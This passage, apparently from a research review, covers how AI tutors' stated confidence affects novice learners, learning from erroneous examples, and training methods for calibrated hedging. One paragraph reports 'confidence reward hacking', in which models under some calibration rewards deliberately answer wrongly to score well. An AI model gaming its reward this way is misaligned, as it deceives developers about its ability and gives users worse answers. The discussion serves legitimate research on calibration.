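A person with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$ is perfectly calibrated. An $\alpha$ below 1 means that the person's probabilities are too extreme, and $\beta$ measures a general lean towards or away from calling cells blasts. Among people who saw the understated probabilities, the average $\alpha$ rose from 0.29 to 0.55, so they were still overconfident, but much less so. If we ignore $\beta$, which was small, cells they judged 90% likely to be blasts were blasts about 65% of the time at first and about 77% afterwards. In the other two groups $\alpha$ hardly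 changed.

A rise in $\alpha$ could come from lowering every judgment by a similar amount or from learning which cells to be less certain about. To separate the two, the researchers rescaled each person's judgments to remove general over- or underconfidence, then looked at the spread of the results. Rescaling cancels the change if someone has only moved every number towards 50%, but the spread grows if they have learned to recognise the hard cells. The spread grew very slightly, by about the same amount in all three groups, including people who had seen only labels. This comparison was exploratory and relied on reading a graph, but it agrees with the accuracy scores, which rose by 3 or 4 percentage points in every group.

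So the group learned only general caution. This is still useful, since a student who is too sure of a topic may stop revising too early. But it would not help a beginner tell which of five sentences about confidence intervals is wrong.

#### One number for two questions

The conflict arises only if the same number has to be used both to tell the learner how likely the classifier is to be right about a cell and to show how sure a novice should be when judging cells without help. The right figure might be 97% for the first purpose and 70% for the second.

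A display could show both figures without misleading anyone, such as "The classifier is 97% sure. People with your amount of practice judge about 7 in 10 cells correctly." The cell experiment didn't test a display like this, and it might work less well than the understated probabilities. The novices had begun with 100 judgments, each followed by the correct answer, and were far too confident throughout. The paper also cites earlier research in which feedback on outcomes did not improve calibration. People may learn caution better by seeing many cautious judgments than by reading that they should be cautious.

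Another possibility is to label the understated probabilities as predictions of what skilled annotators would say and show the classifier's calibrated confidence beside them. The probabilities were poor estimates of the classifier's own accuracy, but the developers had trained it to predict the annotators' judgments. If it predicted those judgments accurately enough, the learner would see the same cautious numbers with a correct label.

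The conflict also grows with the gap in accuracy between the AI and the learner. If the classifier had been right only 70% of the time, its calibrated probabilities would have been modest, and novices could have copied its level of certainty without becoming overconfident. A very accurate AI must be very confident to be calibrated. As chatbots improve, their calibrated confidence in introductory material will become a worse guide to how confident a beginner should be when working without them.

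People may pick up an AI's general level of confidence even if nobody intends them to. The paper cites a 2025 experiment by Jingshu Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in themselves moved towards the average confidence of an AI they worked with, and stayed there. Most participants started out overconfident, and their calibration got worse. If confident prose has the same effect, a beginner could finish a fluent lesson too sure that they understood it. The experiment studied decisions made with an AI's help, so it is only indirect evidence about explanations.

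#### What understatement would cost in an explanation

Learners are supposed to believe most of what an explanation contains, unlike in the cell task, where the probabilities served as examples for learning to judge new pictures. A student in a statistics lesson has to remember the statements themselves, so a chatbot that understates its confidence in them would weaken beliefs the student ought to keep.

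In the earlier example of 100 statements, 10 of them wrong, the honest signal showed 53% confidence for 17 statements and 98% for the other 83. If believing a false statement is five times as bad as having to check one, a reader should check anything below 80%, which here means only the 17. If a designer instead showed 70% for the other 83 to teach caution, the reader should check all 100 by the same rule. The 83 additional checks would find only two more errors, and a reader who noticed how rarely they found anything would probably start to ignore the numbers.

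#### The rule against covert misreporting

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* states that its result "does not license covertly misreporting model uncertainty". According to the paper, any change made for teaching should be disclosed, serve a specific purpose, and be subject to oversight.

A training program for cell images could have a practice mode labelled "These figures are deliberately cautious. Select one to see the classifier's actual confidence." By the same standard, the pop-up about Maddox would be unacceptable as a permanent feature of an error-free tutor, because it gave pupils a false impression of the tutor and no way to correct it. A truthful version could ask pupils to compare each hint with their own working, which might prompt just as much care.

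Telling learners that the probabilities are deliberately understated could also weaken the effect, because they might mentally raise the numbers again. The participants knew that the classifier was about 94% accurate, but the paper describes no instruction telling them that the probabilities understated this. A future experiment could test whether disclosure matters by showing two groups the same understated probabilities and labeling them as understated for only one group.

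For now, the case for understating confidence rests on a single visual task. The novices came from an online recruitment site, saw one classifier at one level of accuracy, and received no instruction beyond the displays. The researchers suggest that an AI might have to respond to a learner's particular mistakes before the learner can tell which cases are hard.

### When a wrong answer can teach

Doubt could also help people learn by making them study an error. In the trial by Steinbach and colleagues, learners improved even though their feedback was always wrong, which suggests that this can happen. Researchers have studied this for much longer with erroneous worked examples, which are written solutions with at least one deliberate mistake. Teachers ask students to find, explain or correct it.

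Cascade theory, as *The influence of the order and congruency* describes it, is one explanation of why wrong examples might help students learn. In this theory, learning proceeds through impasses, reflection and repair. A student reaches an impasse when they don't know how to get from the current step to the next. This makes them reflect on what they know, and in the best case they find the rule they were missing. A wrong example is more likely to cause an impasse than a correct one, which the student may follow smoothly to the end.

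The average benefit of studying erroneous examples is small. *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss, 2025) combined 177 results from 42 papers that compared erroneous examples with correct ones or with ordinary problem-solving, and found an average gain of 0.136 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student who studied erroneous examples would do better than about 55% of the students who didn't, instead of 50%.

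Students learned more from examples containing errors when the materials prompted them to explain the error or explained it for them. *Wrong answers, right learning*, a teaching guide from the University of Maine at Presque Isle, draws similar advice from a 2025 review of 40 studies. It recommends prompts such as "Why is this step wrong?" and warns against overwhelming novices with complicated tasks. According to the review, the benefit also depends on what the student already knows.

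Some experiments found no benefit. Burr, Vorobeva and colleagues (2020), in *Supplementing problem solving with erroneous examples does not improve learning*, added erroneous examples to an online fractions tutor, but this did not help undergraduates learn more. In *The Effectiveness of Incorrect Examples and Comparison When Learning About Decimal Magnitude*, students learned no more from comparing wrong and right examples directly than from studying them one after another, and in one case direct comparison was worse for some students. The paper suggests that comparing examples may overwhelm some people and that misconceptions take time to correct.

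#### Errors that novices can find

The type of error matters as much for worked examples as it does for chatbots. In *Learning programming from erroneous worked-examples* (2021), Beege, Schneider and colleagues gave 128 students program code with syntax errors, errors of meaning, both or neither. A syntax error, such as a missing bracket, breaks the rules of the programming language. An error of meaning, such as a loop that stops one item too early, leaves valid code that does the wrong thing.

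The students usually found and fixed the syntax errors, and those who were given them learned more. They rarely found the errors of meaning, which had no effect on their learning. This supports the earlier suggestion that slips and plausible misconceptions affect beginners differently. Learners have to notice an error before they can learn from it, and a misconception like sentence 3 is easy to miss because it reads smoothly.

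A learner who misses an error may learn nothing from it or may learn something false. Beege and colleagues found no harm from the errors of meaning, whereas the learners in the 2025 statistics study did much worse after a chatbot's errors. One likely reason is that a chatbot's wrong explanation gives a false general rule, while a bug in one piece of code does not. A student who overlooks a loop that stops too early may still know how loops work, but one who believes sentence 3 has learned the wrong definition.

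Marking errors can make up for what novices don't know. In lessons on probability, Große and Renkl (2007) found that erroneous examples helped advanced students apply what they had learned to quite different problems. Novices did significantly better when the examples highlighted the errors, while highlighting made no difference to advanced students. This suggests that targeted signals can help beginners learn from errors.

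Researchers disagree about whether beginners benefit less than others from erroneous examples. *Individual Differences in Detecting and Correcting Logical Errors in Mathematical Texts* notes that such examples help students learn rules in subjects such as mathematics and physics if they already have suitable knowledge. But Barbieri and Booth (2016) found that incorrect examples especially helped students who knew little beforehand. They suggested that the examples drew attention to common errors and to the important parts of a problem. Both findings could hold if novices gain most when the material shows them where the error is.

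#### How a chatbot's error differs from a teaching example

According to *Learning from errors?*, a paper on medical students learning statistics, a good erroneous example contains a common misconception, a few prompts or hints, and the correct solution. A chatbot's accidental error comes with little of this help, even when the chatbot hedges.

| What the learner sees | Knows that something may be wrong | Knows where | Has a prompt to explain the error | Sees the correct version |
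|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erroneous example with full support | Yes | Yes, if the example marks the error | Yes | Yes |
| Chatbot error with no signal | No | No | No | No |
| Chatbot error with a hedge on every sentence | Yes | No | No | No |
| Chatbot error with a highlight | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Chatbot error with a hedge that names the doubt and a check | Yes | Yes | Partly | Only after a successful check |

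A highlight or hedge can direct a beginner to the sentence that contains an error. The beginner still has to work out what is wrong with it, and most of the learning should happen then. Without a prompt or a correct version, a student might remember only that something about the number 95 was doubtful.

A chatbot could instead present a known misconception as a deliberate example. For sentence 3, it might write: "A student says that the true mean has a 95% probability of lying between 168 cm and 172 cm. This is a common mistake. Suppose 100 researchers each measure a different sample of adults from the town. What would change from one researcher to the next, and what would stay the same?" After the learner answers, the chatbot would give the correct interpretation.

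This approach is honest because the chatbot labels the false statement as false from the start. It also doesn't depend on the chatbot's confidence in its own answers. But someone has to know that the statement is a misconception. If the chatbot repeats sentence 3 every time, it won't offer it as an example of a mistake, so a teacher or textbook would have to supply a list of misconceptions. That is feasible for an introductory course, where the same few come up every year.

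Some designers go further and have an AI make mistakes without marking them. *Beyond the Perfect Assistant* (2026) describes AlgoGPT, a programming tutor with a mode in which the student gives instructions and the AI deliberately writes code with subtle mistakes or incomplete logic. The aim is to make students review and reflect on the code. Beege's results are a reason for caution, because novices seldom found subtle errors of logic. The tutor would also need to tell students that the mode includes planted errors and, before they move on, correct any they missed.

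### Judging the AI's work and correcting one's own

If students can learn from errors, regular practice at judging AI answers might make them better at the subject. In *Is Solving Better Than Evaluating GenAI Solutions?*, Dickey, Mertzanidis and Psomas (2026) tested this with 220 students in a third-year algorithms course at Purdue University. For the first three of six assignments, half of the working groups solved a hard problem themselves. The other half asked ChatGPT to solve the same kind of problem, then had to identify and explain the errors in its solution. The groups swapped tasks for the last three assignments.

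The students earned higher marks on the homework when they judged solutions than when they solved problems, but the two groups did not differ significantly on the midterm, the final exam or the exam questions designed to match the homework. Neither task was therefore clearly better. The groups' work also differed in only one exercise in four, worth 10 of the 100 marks, and by the final exam both groups had done both kinds of work.

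These students had more help than a typical chatbot user. They knew to look for errors, and their teachers had chosen problems that GPT-4o consistently got wrong. They had also completed two years of university study. Explaining the AI's errors still gave them no measurable advantage in exams, so a beginner should not expect to learn much just from noticing a hedge. Dickey and colleagues suggest that students may need guidance to go beyond diagnosing simple errors.

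A laboratory study by Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026), *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*, gives a more favourable picture of checking. The researchers taught game theory or Python to 318 university students who had not studied the subject before. Of these, 212 could use GPT-4o while they learned and did an assignment, and all 318 then took an exam without it. The researchers classified the 212 by how they mainly used the AI during the assignment.

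- 75 copied its answers with little thought of their own.
- 63 tried the problem before asking.
- 38 did not use it.
- 24 found and corrected its errors.
- 12 checked its answers against their own reasoning.

Students who tried first, checked answers or corrected errors tended to score higher on the exam. Those who copied or didn't use the AI did about as well as students who had no access to it. The habits linked to higher scores were more common among students with stronger prior knowledge. Differences in these habits statistically accounted for 19% of the link between prior knowledge and exam scores in game theory and 32% in Python.

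Making beginners check might not raise their scores as much. The researchers randomly assigned access to the AI, but the students chose how to use it, and a student who can find an error in game theory probably understands more game theory already. The study can show that few newcomers check without being asked, but the AI gave no signals of doubt, so the researchers couldn't measure what a well-placed hedge would change.

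All the students who mainly corrected errors were in the game theory course. GPT-4o got almost all of the Python assignment right, so students there had hardly any errors to correct. As chatbots become more accurate, students will have fewer chances to learn from accidental mistakes, and teachers who want students to practise on errors will have to supply the errors themselves.

Students make many errors themselves, though. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) studied 400 adults who had failed a simple problem that asked for an equation for the length of a fence. They then practised on three harder problems. One asked for the equation of a rectangular yard with 500 feet of fencing and a 10-foot gap for a gate ($2x+2y-10=500$). After each attempt, a participant either received the correct answer alone, a general explanation or an explanation of their particular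 mistake, or talked with an AI tutor that asked guiding questions.

The tutor's questions led participants to the correct equation after 64% of their errors. On harder versions of the practised problems, these participants scored 9 percentage points (0.24 standard deviations) higher than the groups that read explanations. The difference is only just significant (p = 0.048), and the advantage did not extend to questions that required other skills. The conversations took 13.3 minutes on average, compared with about 7 for reading explanations, so some of the gain may come from the extra time.

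Participants rated explanations as more helpful than the correct answer alone, but did not reliably learn more from them. This is relevant to the earlier choice between printing the correct reading of sentence 3 and asking the learner to work it out. Asher and colleagues provide some support for asking the learner, at least when a novice needs to practise a skill. Their test came immediately after the session, so it can't show whether the advantage would last until an exam.

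The tutor in this experiment also had the correct equation in its instructions, so its questions led towards the right answer. A chatbot explaining a subject from memory has no such safeguard. If it repeats the misconception about confidence intervals, its questions could lead a beginner to sentence 3, and the beginner might believe it more firmly because they worked it out themselves.

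## Training a model to say where it might be wrong

Sentence 3 falsely claims that the true mean has a 95% probability of lying between 168 cm and 172 cm. Whether a chatbot warns a beginner about it depends largely on the chatbot's training. Language models first learn to predict the next token in a large body of text. Developers then train them further with examples and rewards, which influence whether a doubtful answer comes out as a plain statement, a hedge or "I don't know". Much of this further training has favoured plain statements.

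### How preference training can discourage hedges

In preference training, people compare answers to the same question and choose the one they like better. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a program that predicts which answer people would prefer. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well with the reward model. If people tend to choose the answer that sounds surer, the reward model gives hedged answers low scores and the chatbot learns to leave the hedges out.

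*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, cite earlier work in which models trained on human feedback were worse calibrated than models without such training. That work attributed the difference to preference data that penalised hedging. A rater who doesn't know the subject, like a novice, can't tell a confident false answer from a confident true one.

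Preference training and related methods have also reduced some kinds of false statements, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, according to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). Models lose hedges because of which answers raters choose, so a developer could use the same method to teach hedging by changing which answers count as better.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

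Tests of language models create a similar incentive. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares a model to a student in a difficult exam. If a correct answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, a model whose best answer has a probability $p$ of being right averages $p$ points by guessing and zero by saying "I don't know", so guessing gives a higher average score even when $p$ is 1%.

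Their 2025 preprint lists ten popular tests of language models. Nine grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives partial credit at most. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered nearly every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong, while GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors. Developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and models, so a technique that prevents errors can appear to make a model worse if it also prevents a few lucky guesses.

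According to the same research, models often have to guess because some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model that has finished only its first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. But thousands of pages explain introductory statistics, so a model that writes sentence 3 has more likely copied a common mistake than guessed. Giving credit for "I don't know" would therefore probably not make it express doubt.

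### A penalty that makes abstaining worthwhile

Exams can discourage guessing by deducting points for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $L$, then answering is worthwhile when

$$p-L(1-p)>0,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac{L}{1+L}.$$

A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75% and a penalty of 9 at 90%. The right penalty depends on how much harm an error does. In the earlier example, believing a false statement was five times as bad as having to check a statement, so the reader needed to be at least 80% sure to skip the check. A penalty of 4 gives the model the same threshold.

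Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for errors in each test question, so that a model can guess when there is no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. They tried this on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple method for reducing errors, in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers conflict. This method reduced errors but also lowered accuracy when the questions didn't include scoring rules, whereas it improved the score at every penalty when they did. With no penalty, abstaining has no benefit, so the model used the method to choose the better of its two answers.

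Without the extra step, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to everything. The models responded to the instruction by abstaining more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. The experiment compared ways of scoring and did not train any of the models.

Abstaining can also withhold a useful explanation. If a chatbot must be at least 75% sure to answer and is only 70% sure what a confidence interval means, it would give a beginner nothing, although a definition clearly marked as uncertain could be a good starting point. Rewarding the model for stating the right degree of confidence allows it to give that definition.

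### Deriving a reward for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model give an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $y=1$ for a right answer and $y=0$ for a wrong one, the reward is correctness minus the squared confidence error:

$$R=y-(q-y)^2.$$

A right answer earns $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is

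$$p\left[1-(1-q)^2\right]-(1-p)\,q^2=2pq-q^2=p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

The last form shows that the model's average score is highest when $q=p$. A model that is right 70% of the time scores 0.49 on average if it states 0.7, 0.45 if it states 0.5, and 0.40 if it states 1. A scoring rule is called proper if stating the true probability gives the best average score.

A model that states its confidence honestly earns $p^2$ on average, which rises with $p$, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. But if the reward consisted only of the squared error, a model with a 70% chance of being right would lose 0.21 on average even if it stated its confidence honestly. It could avoid that loss by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence, which would be perfectly calibrated but useless.

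Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. They report that it can arise on practical sets of questions, where models get some questions wrong on purpose. Adding one point for a correct answer doesn't always prevent it. Another proper rule uses the logarithm of the stated confidence and penalises confident errors without limit. Under that rule with the extra point, a model with a 30% chance of being right scores about −0.31 on average if it is honest and close to 0 if it answers wrongly on purpose.

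Tan and colleagues also connect the squared-error reward to the exam penalties. Suppose a model that states a confidence of $q$ has to answer at every threshold $t$ below $q$ and abstain at every threshold above it. A wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ at threshold $t$. If each threshold has weight $2(1-t)$, a right answer earns

$$\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,dt=1-(1-q)^2,$$

and a wrong one earns

$$-\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt=-q^2.$$

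These are the two parts of the squared-error reward. A developer who uses it therefore trains the model for readers with many different tolerances for error at once. Other weights produce rewards that penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse, and in experiments the trained models tended to err in the direction the weights would suggest. A tutor that was too cautious would weaken learners' belief in the many statements it gets right.

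### Results with confidence rewards

Damani and colleagues used their reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that came with paragraphs of evidence. For two thirds of the questions, they had removed some or all of the evidence needed, so uncertainty was often justified. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

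| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Questions like those in training** | | | |
| None beyond the original model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Correctness minus squared confidence error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| **Six other sets of questions** | | | |
| None beyond the original model | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
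| Correctness minus squared confidence error | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After training for correctness only, the model's confidence did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The new reward raised AUROC to nearly 0.7 on both kinds of question, and this improvement matters more to a beginner than the one in calibration. Still, an AUROC of 0.68 would produce many false alarms, and on unfamiliar kinds of question the model's stated confidence was off by about 21 percentage points (a calibration error of 0.21).

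The researchers also had the model write a short analysis of its uncertainty before it stated a number, but this alone did little. The model trained only for correctness still had a calibration error of 0.34 when it wrote the analysis. The model trained with the new reward had an error of 0.09 without one, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

The confidence term sometimes lowers accuracy in practice, though in theory it shouldn't. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained other models with the same reward and tested them on mathematics. A version of Llama 8B was 59.5% accurate after training for correctness only and 52.1% accurate with the confidence term. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. The proof shows which behaviour earns the most reward, but it can't guarantee that training will find it.

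Lee and Lee recover part of the loss by having the model state separate confidences in its reasoning and its answer. When the answer is right, the model loses reward if the two confidences differ. When the answer is wrong, it loses reward for stating confidence in its reasoning. Llama's accuracy was 56.7% with this version. The method is appealing for teaching because a learner studies the reasoning as well as the answer. But the training checks only the final answer, so the model can still earn full reward for a right answer reached by faulty reasoning if it states high confidence in both.

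Wu, Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics and tested it on SimpleQA (*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Its calibration error was about the same as Grok 4's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's, although it knew far fewer of the answers. This suggests that a model can learn to state its confidence in one subject and use the skill in another. But calibration error alone is weak evidence of this, because a model that knows very little can get a low error by always stating low confidence.

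These methods have an advantage for sentence 3 because the reward depends on whether an answer is true. A model that repeats a misconception in every sample loses reward each time it states the misconception confidently, so it could learn to express doubt about errors that checking its answers for agreement would never reveal. For misconceptions outside the training questions, this can work only if the model has some internal signal that distinguishes them from true statements. Probes found such a signal in the earlier comparison of repeated errors. But developers need a reliable answer key, which is much easier to get for short questions than for every sentence of an explanation.

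### Faithful Uncertainty Tuning

Training for faithful uncertainty needs no answer key, because the aim is only that hedges should match the model's own confidence. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, call their method Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. It works in four steps:

1. Sample ten answers to each question from the model.
2. Compare each answer with the other nine, and count the share that don't contradict it.
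3. Look up a hedge for that share in a table based on how people interpret probability words, and put it in the answer.
4. Fine-tune the model on the questions and hedged answers, meaning train it further until it writes such answers by itself.

In the earlier sampling example, six of ten answers gave the required sample as "four times" as large, three gave "twice" and one gave "eight times". Each "four times" answer agrees with five of the other nine (56%), so it becomes "It is likely that the sample must be four times as large". Each "twice" answer agrees with two of the other nine (22%), so it becomes "It is unlikely that the sample must be twice as large". The "eight times" answer agrees with none and gets the word "impossible". All ten go into the training data, so the model should keep giving each answer about as often as before, but with a hedge.

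The researchers fine-tuned three open models on 5,654 trivia questions from PopQA. In one version, another model wrote the hedge into the sentence. In a second, which needed less computation, a program added a phrase such as "It is likely" at the end. In a third, a small extra component read the model's activations and produced a number. The table gives the results for OLMo2 13B on cMFG, the faithfulness score described earlier. A perfect score is 1, and a model that never hedges scores about 0.5.

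| Version | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Original model, told to express uncertainty | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Trained, hedge in the sentence | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Trained, hedge at the end | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Trained, number | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Training clearly did more than instructing the model to express uncertainty. The share of questions answered correctly fell by up to 3.6 percentage points. A different set of hedges, such as "maybe" and "good chance", worked equally well.

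A model that always sounded 50% sure would score about 0.75, so the scores are less impressive than they look. On PopQA, 98% of the numbers in the third version were between 10% and 70%, and none were above 80%. Some of that version's high score may come from giving numbers near the middle. The version with hedges in the sentence used the whole range, so its score is better evidence that the hedges followed the model's confidence.

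However, its wording could confuse a novice. The original model answered only about a quarter of the PopQA questions correctly, and after training, 54% of the answers contained "impossible" or "almost impossible". Asked who directed the film *Two of Us*, the model named a person but rated them unlikely to be the director. The hedge matched the model's uncertainty, because the model seldom gave the same name when asked again, but a beginner could reasonably read the answer as evidence about the film. "I don't know" would be clearer. An introductory lesson would have the opposite problem, since most of its statements would probably be marked "certain" or "very likely".

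If all ten answers repeat sentence 3, it will even be marked "certain" in the training data. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't stop a model from being confidently wrong. They also trained and tested it only on short answers, at least 98% of which contained a single claim.

Even so, hedges that follow agreement can help readers separate right answers from wrong ones. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) used a similar method on Qwen3-8B in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*. The AUROC of the model's wording rose from 0.50 to 0.73 on Natural Questions, but only from 0.48 to 0.58 on SimpleQA, which has harder questions.

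Tao and colleagues also found that some models hedged well without further training when told to. On SimpleQA, an instruction to hedge when uncertain raised the AUROC of Claude Sonnet 4's wording from 0.62 to 0.82, but GPT-5's only from 0.50 to 0.53. Developers have since replaced both models. A designer should try such an instruction before training a model, but can't assume it will work.

### Rewarding what the reader concludes

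A hedge can match a model's confidence and still mislead people who misread it. Some researchers therefore base the reward on what a reader does with the text. In *LACIE*, one language model, the speaker, answers trivia questions, and another, the listener, decides whether to accept each answer. The training has five main steps:

1. The speaker writes ten answers to each of 10,000 questions.
2. A program removes the answer itself from the text and leaves the wording around it.
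3. The listener, told to ignore what it knows, estimates how likely it would be to accept the answer.
4. The researchers compare its decision with the correct answer.
5. They train the speaker to prefer the texts that led to better decisions.

Accepting a right answer and rejecting a wrong one count as equally good. Rejecting a right answer is worse, and accepting a wrong one is worst. The method is the preference training described above with a different judge, and a confident tone now raises the reward when the answer is right and lowers it when the answer is wrong.

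The researchers then tested the speaker, Mistral-7B, by having five people judge its answers to 100 trivia questions. They left out the questions that participants could answer themselves, which makes the test unusually relevant to novices.

| What participants did | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right answers | 31 | 30 |
| Rejected right answers | 6 | 7 |
| Accepted wrong answers | 32 | 17 |
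| Rejected wrong answers | 10 | 24 |

Over-reliance fell from 76% to 41%, while under-reliance hardly changed (16% before and 19% after). Few of the experiments on hedges and highlighting reduced over-reliance this much with so little change in under-reliance. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only five participants. Part of the improvement probably came from cases where the model gave no answer, so participants had nothing to accept. In a separate automatic test, the share of questions it left unanswered rose from under 1% to 25%.

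The training also seems to help with misconceptions. On TruthfulQA, a test built around popular false beliefs, an automatic judge rated 55% of answers truthful, up from 27%, and 90% informative, down from 99%. The speaker had trained only on trivia, so this is encouraging for errors like the one in sentence 3, though a model can raise its truthfulness score by declining to answer.

The speaker also became more forceful when it was right, which was less welcome. It added more detail, and it explained one correct answer about Pearl Harbor with "Duh". That tone could discourage learners from asking questions. Steyvers's results on longer explanations suggest that the added detail could also make the speaker's remaining errors more convincing.

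#### Paragraphs instead of short answers

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, extended the idea to whole paragraphs, which are closer to what a learner reads. They sampled many paragraphs on each topic from Llama 2 7B and had another model summarise them, stating confidence in each claim based on how often it appeared. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on these summaries and had it write new paragraphs. A simulated reader used each paragraph to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer.

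Suppose the question is whether the interval of 168 cm to 172 cm has a 95% probability of containing the true mean. The correct answer is no. These made-up readings show how the reward would work:

| What the paragraph does | Reader's probability for "no" | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| States sentence 3 plainly | 5% | −3.00 |
| Hedges sentence 3 | 40% | −0.92 |
| Gives the correct interpretation | 90% | −0.11 |

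The model earns the most reward for teaching correctly and the next most for hedging in the right place. The logarithmic reward also gives it no reason to answer wrongly on purpose here, because the reward depends on how strongly the reader believes the true answer, not on how confident the model says it is in its own answer.

In tests, simulated and human readers made better-calibrated forecasts after reading these paragraphs than after reading paragraphs from a model trained only to be correct. Accuracy was about the same or better. The model also attached reasonable confidence to individual claims when it wrote biographies, a task it had not been trained for.

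A hedge can still mislead. In a biography of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne, the model wrote, "I am uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland." Byrne was born in South Africa. A beginner would reasonably conclude that he was born in one of the two countries named, so the hedge could create a false belief even though it expresses real doubt.

### What would change with a simulated novice

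The simulated reader's knowledge affects what the model learns. An expert would reject sentence 3 however confidently the model stated it, so the model would gain nothing from hedging it. This is why the *LACIE* listener had to ignore what it knew and couldn't see the answer. Band and colleagues likewise told their readers to set aside what they knew.

But novices differ from readers with no knowledge, because many already believe that "95% confidence" means a 95% probability. Suppose a mild hedge would lower a neutral reader's belief in sentence 3 to 60%, but a reader with this misconception only to 80%. The hedge would score −0.92 with the neutral reader and −1.61 with the other. Training with the second reader would therefore favour stronger signals, such as a direct statement that the obvious interpretation is a common mistake. It would also teach a model that has learned the correct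 interpretation to explain it in a way that overcomes the misconception.

The choices open to the reader matter too. The *LACIE* listener could only accept or reject an answer. In the earlier example of 100 statements, flags helped only the reader who checked the flagged statements in a good source. Training with a reader who can't check will therefore undervalue the flags that help novices most. A better simulation would let the reader look something up, with a penalty for doing so, and would reflect how seldom people open sources and how often they misunderstand them.

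The reward could also depend on how well the simulated novice solves new problems after the explanation is taken away. This would discourage signals that lead to good decisions while the explanation is visible but teach nothing. It would also be harder to do well, because the simulated novice would have to learn and forget as a person does, and models are already bad at pretending not to know something. Stengel-Eskin's team removed the answers from the text because the listener often failed to ignore its own knowledge.

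*LACIE* comes closest to training for novices. No published training run appears to have used a simulated beginner who has misconceptions, can choose whether to check what it is told, and is tested later. Researchers would need to test whether simulated learners behave enough like real ones, because a model trained with a poor simulation could learn wording that works on the simulated reader but not on people.

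### What developers' written rules ask for

Kalai and colleagues point out that OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave give only a rough ranking, in which a correct answer is better than no answer and no answer is better than a wrong one. Any penalty for errors fits that ranking. With a penalty of 0.01, the model should answer whenever it is more than 1% sure, and with a penalty of 100, only when it is more than 99% sure.

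In May 2024, OpenAI published the first version of these rules as its Model Spec, which also ranked hedged answers. From best to worst, the order was a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The squared-error reward produces the same order. If "confident" means 100%, a hedge means 50% and no answer earns 0, the five outcomes earn 1, 0.75, 0, −0.25 and −1. The May 2024 version also discouraged percentages unless the user asked for them, which suits conversation, although percentages are the clearer of the two formats.

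Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should be calibrated and open about its confidence. The constitution also counts needless caveats as a fault, so hedging every sentence would violate it just as false certainty would.

Google describes five teaching principles behind LearnLM, its family of models for education: encouraging active learning, managing cognitive load, adapting to the learner, stimulating curiosity and deepening metacognition (learners' awareness of their own thinking). None of the five is about marking the model's own doubtful statements. The principle on metacognition could cover it, since learners who know which parts of an explanation are doubtful can better judge what they have understood.

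## Testing whether the signals work

A developer who has trained a chatbot to hedge still has to find out whether the hedges help novices. This requires testing separately whether the hedges fall on the chatbot's errors, whether novices act on the hedges, and whether novices know more when they can no longer use the chatbot.

A signal can carry information about errors and still not help readers. *Alvorada-Bench* (2025) reports that language models answering Brazilian university entrance questions were right more than 90% of the time when they reported low uncertainty, and less often as their uncertainty rose. But the matched wording in Steyvers's experiment didn't help readers answer more questions correctly.

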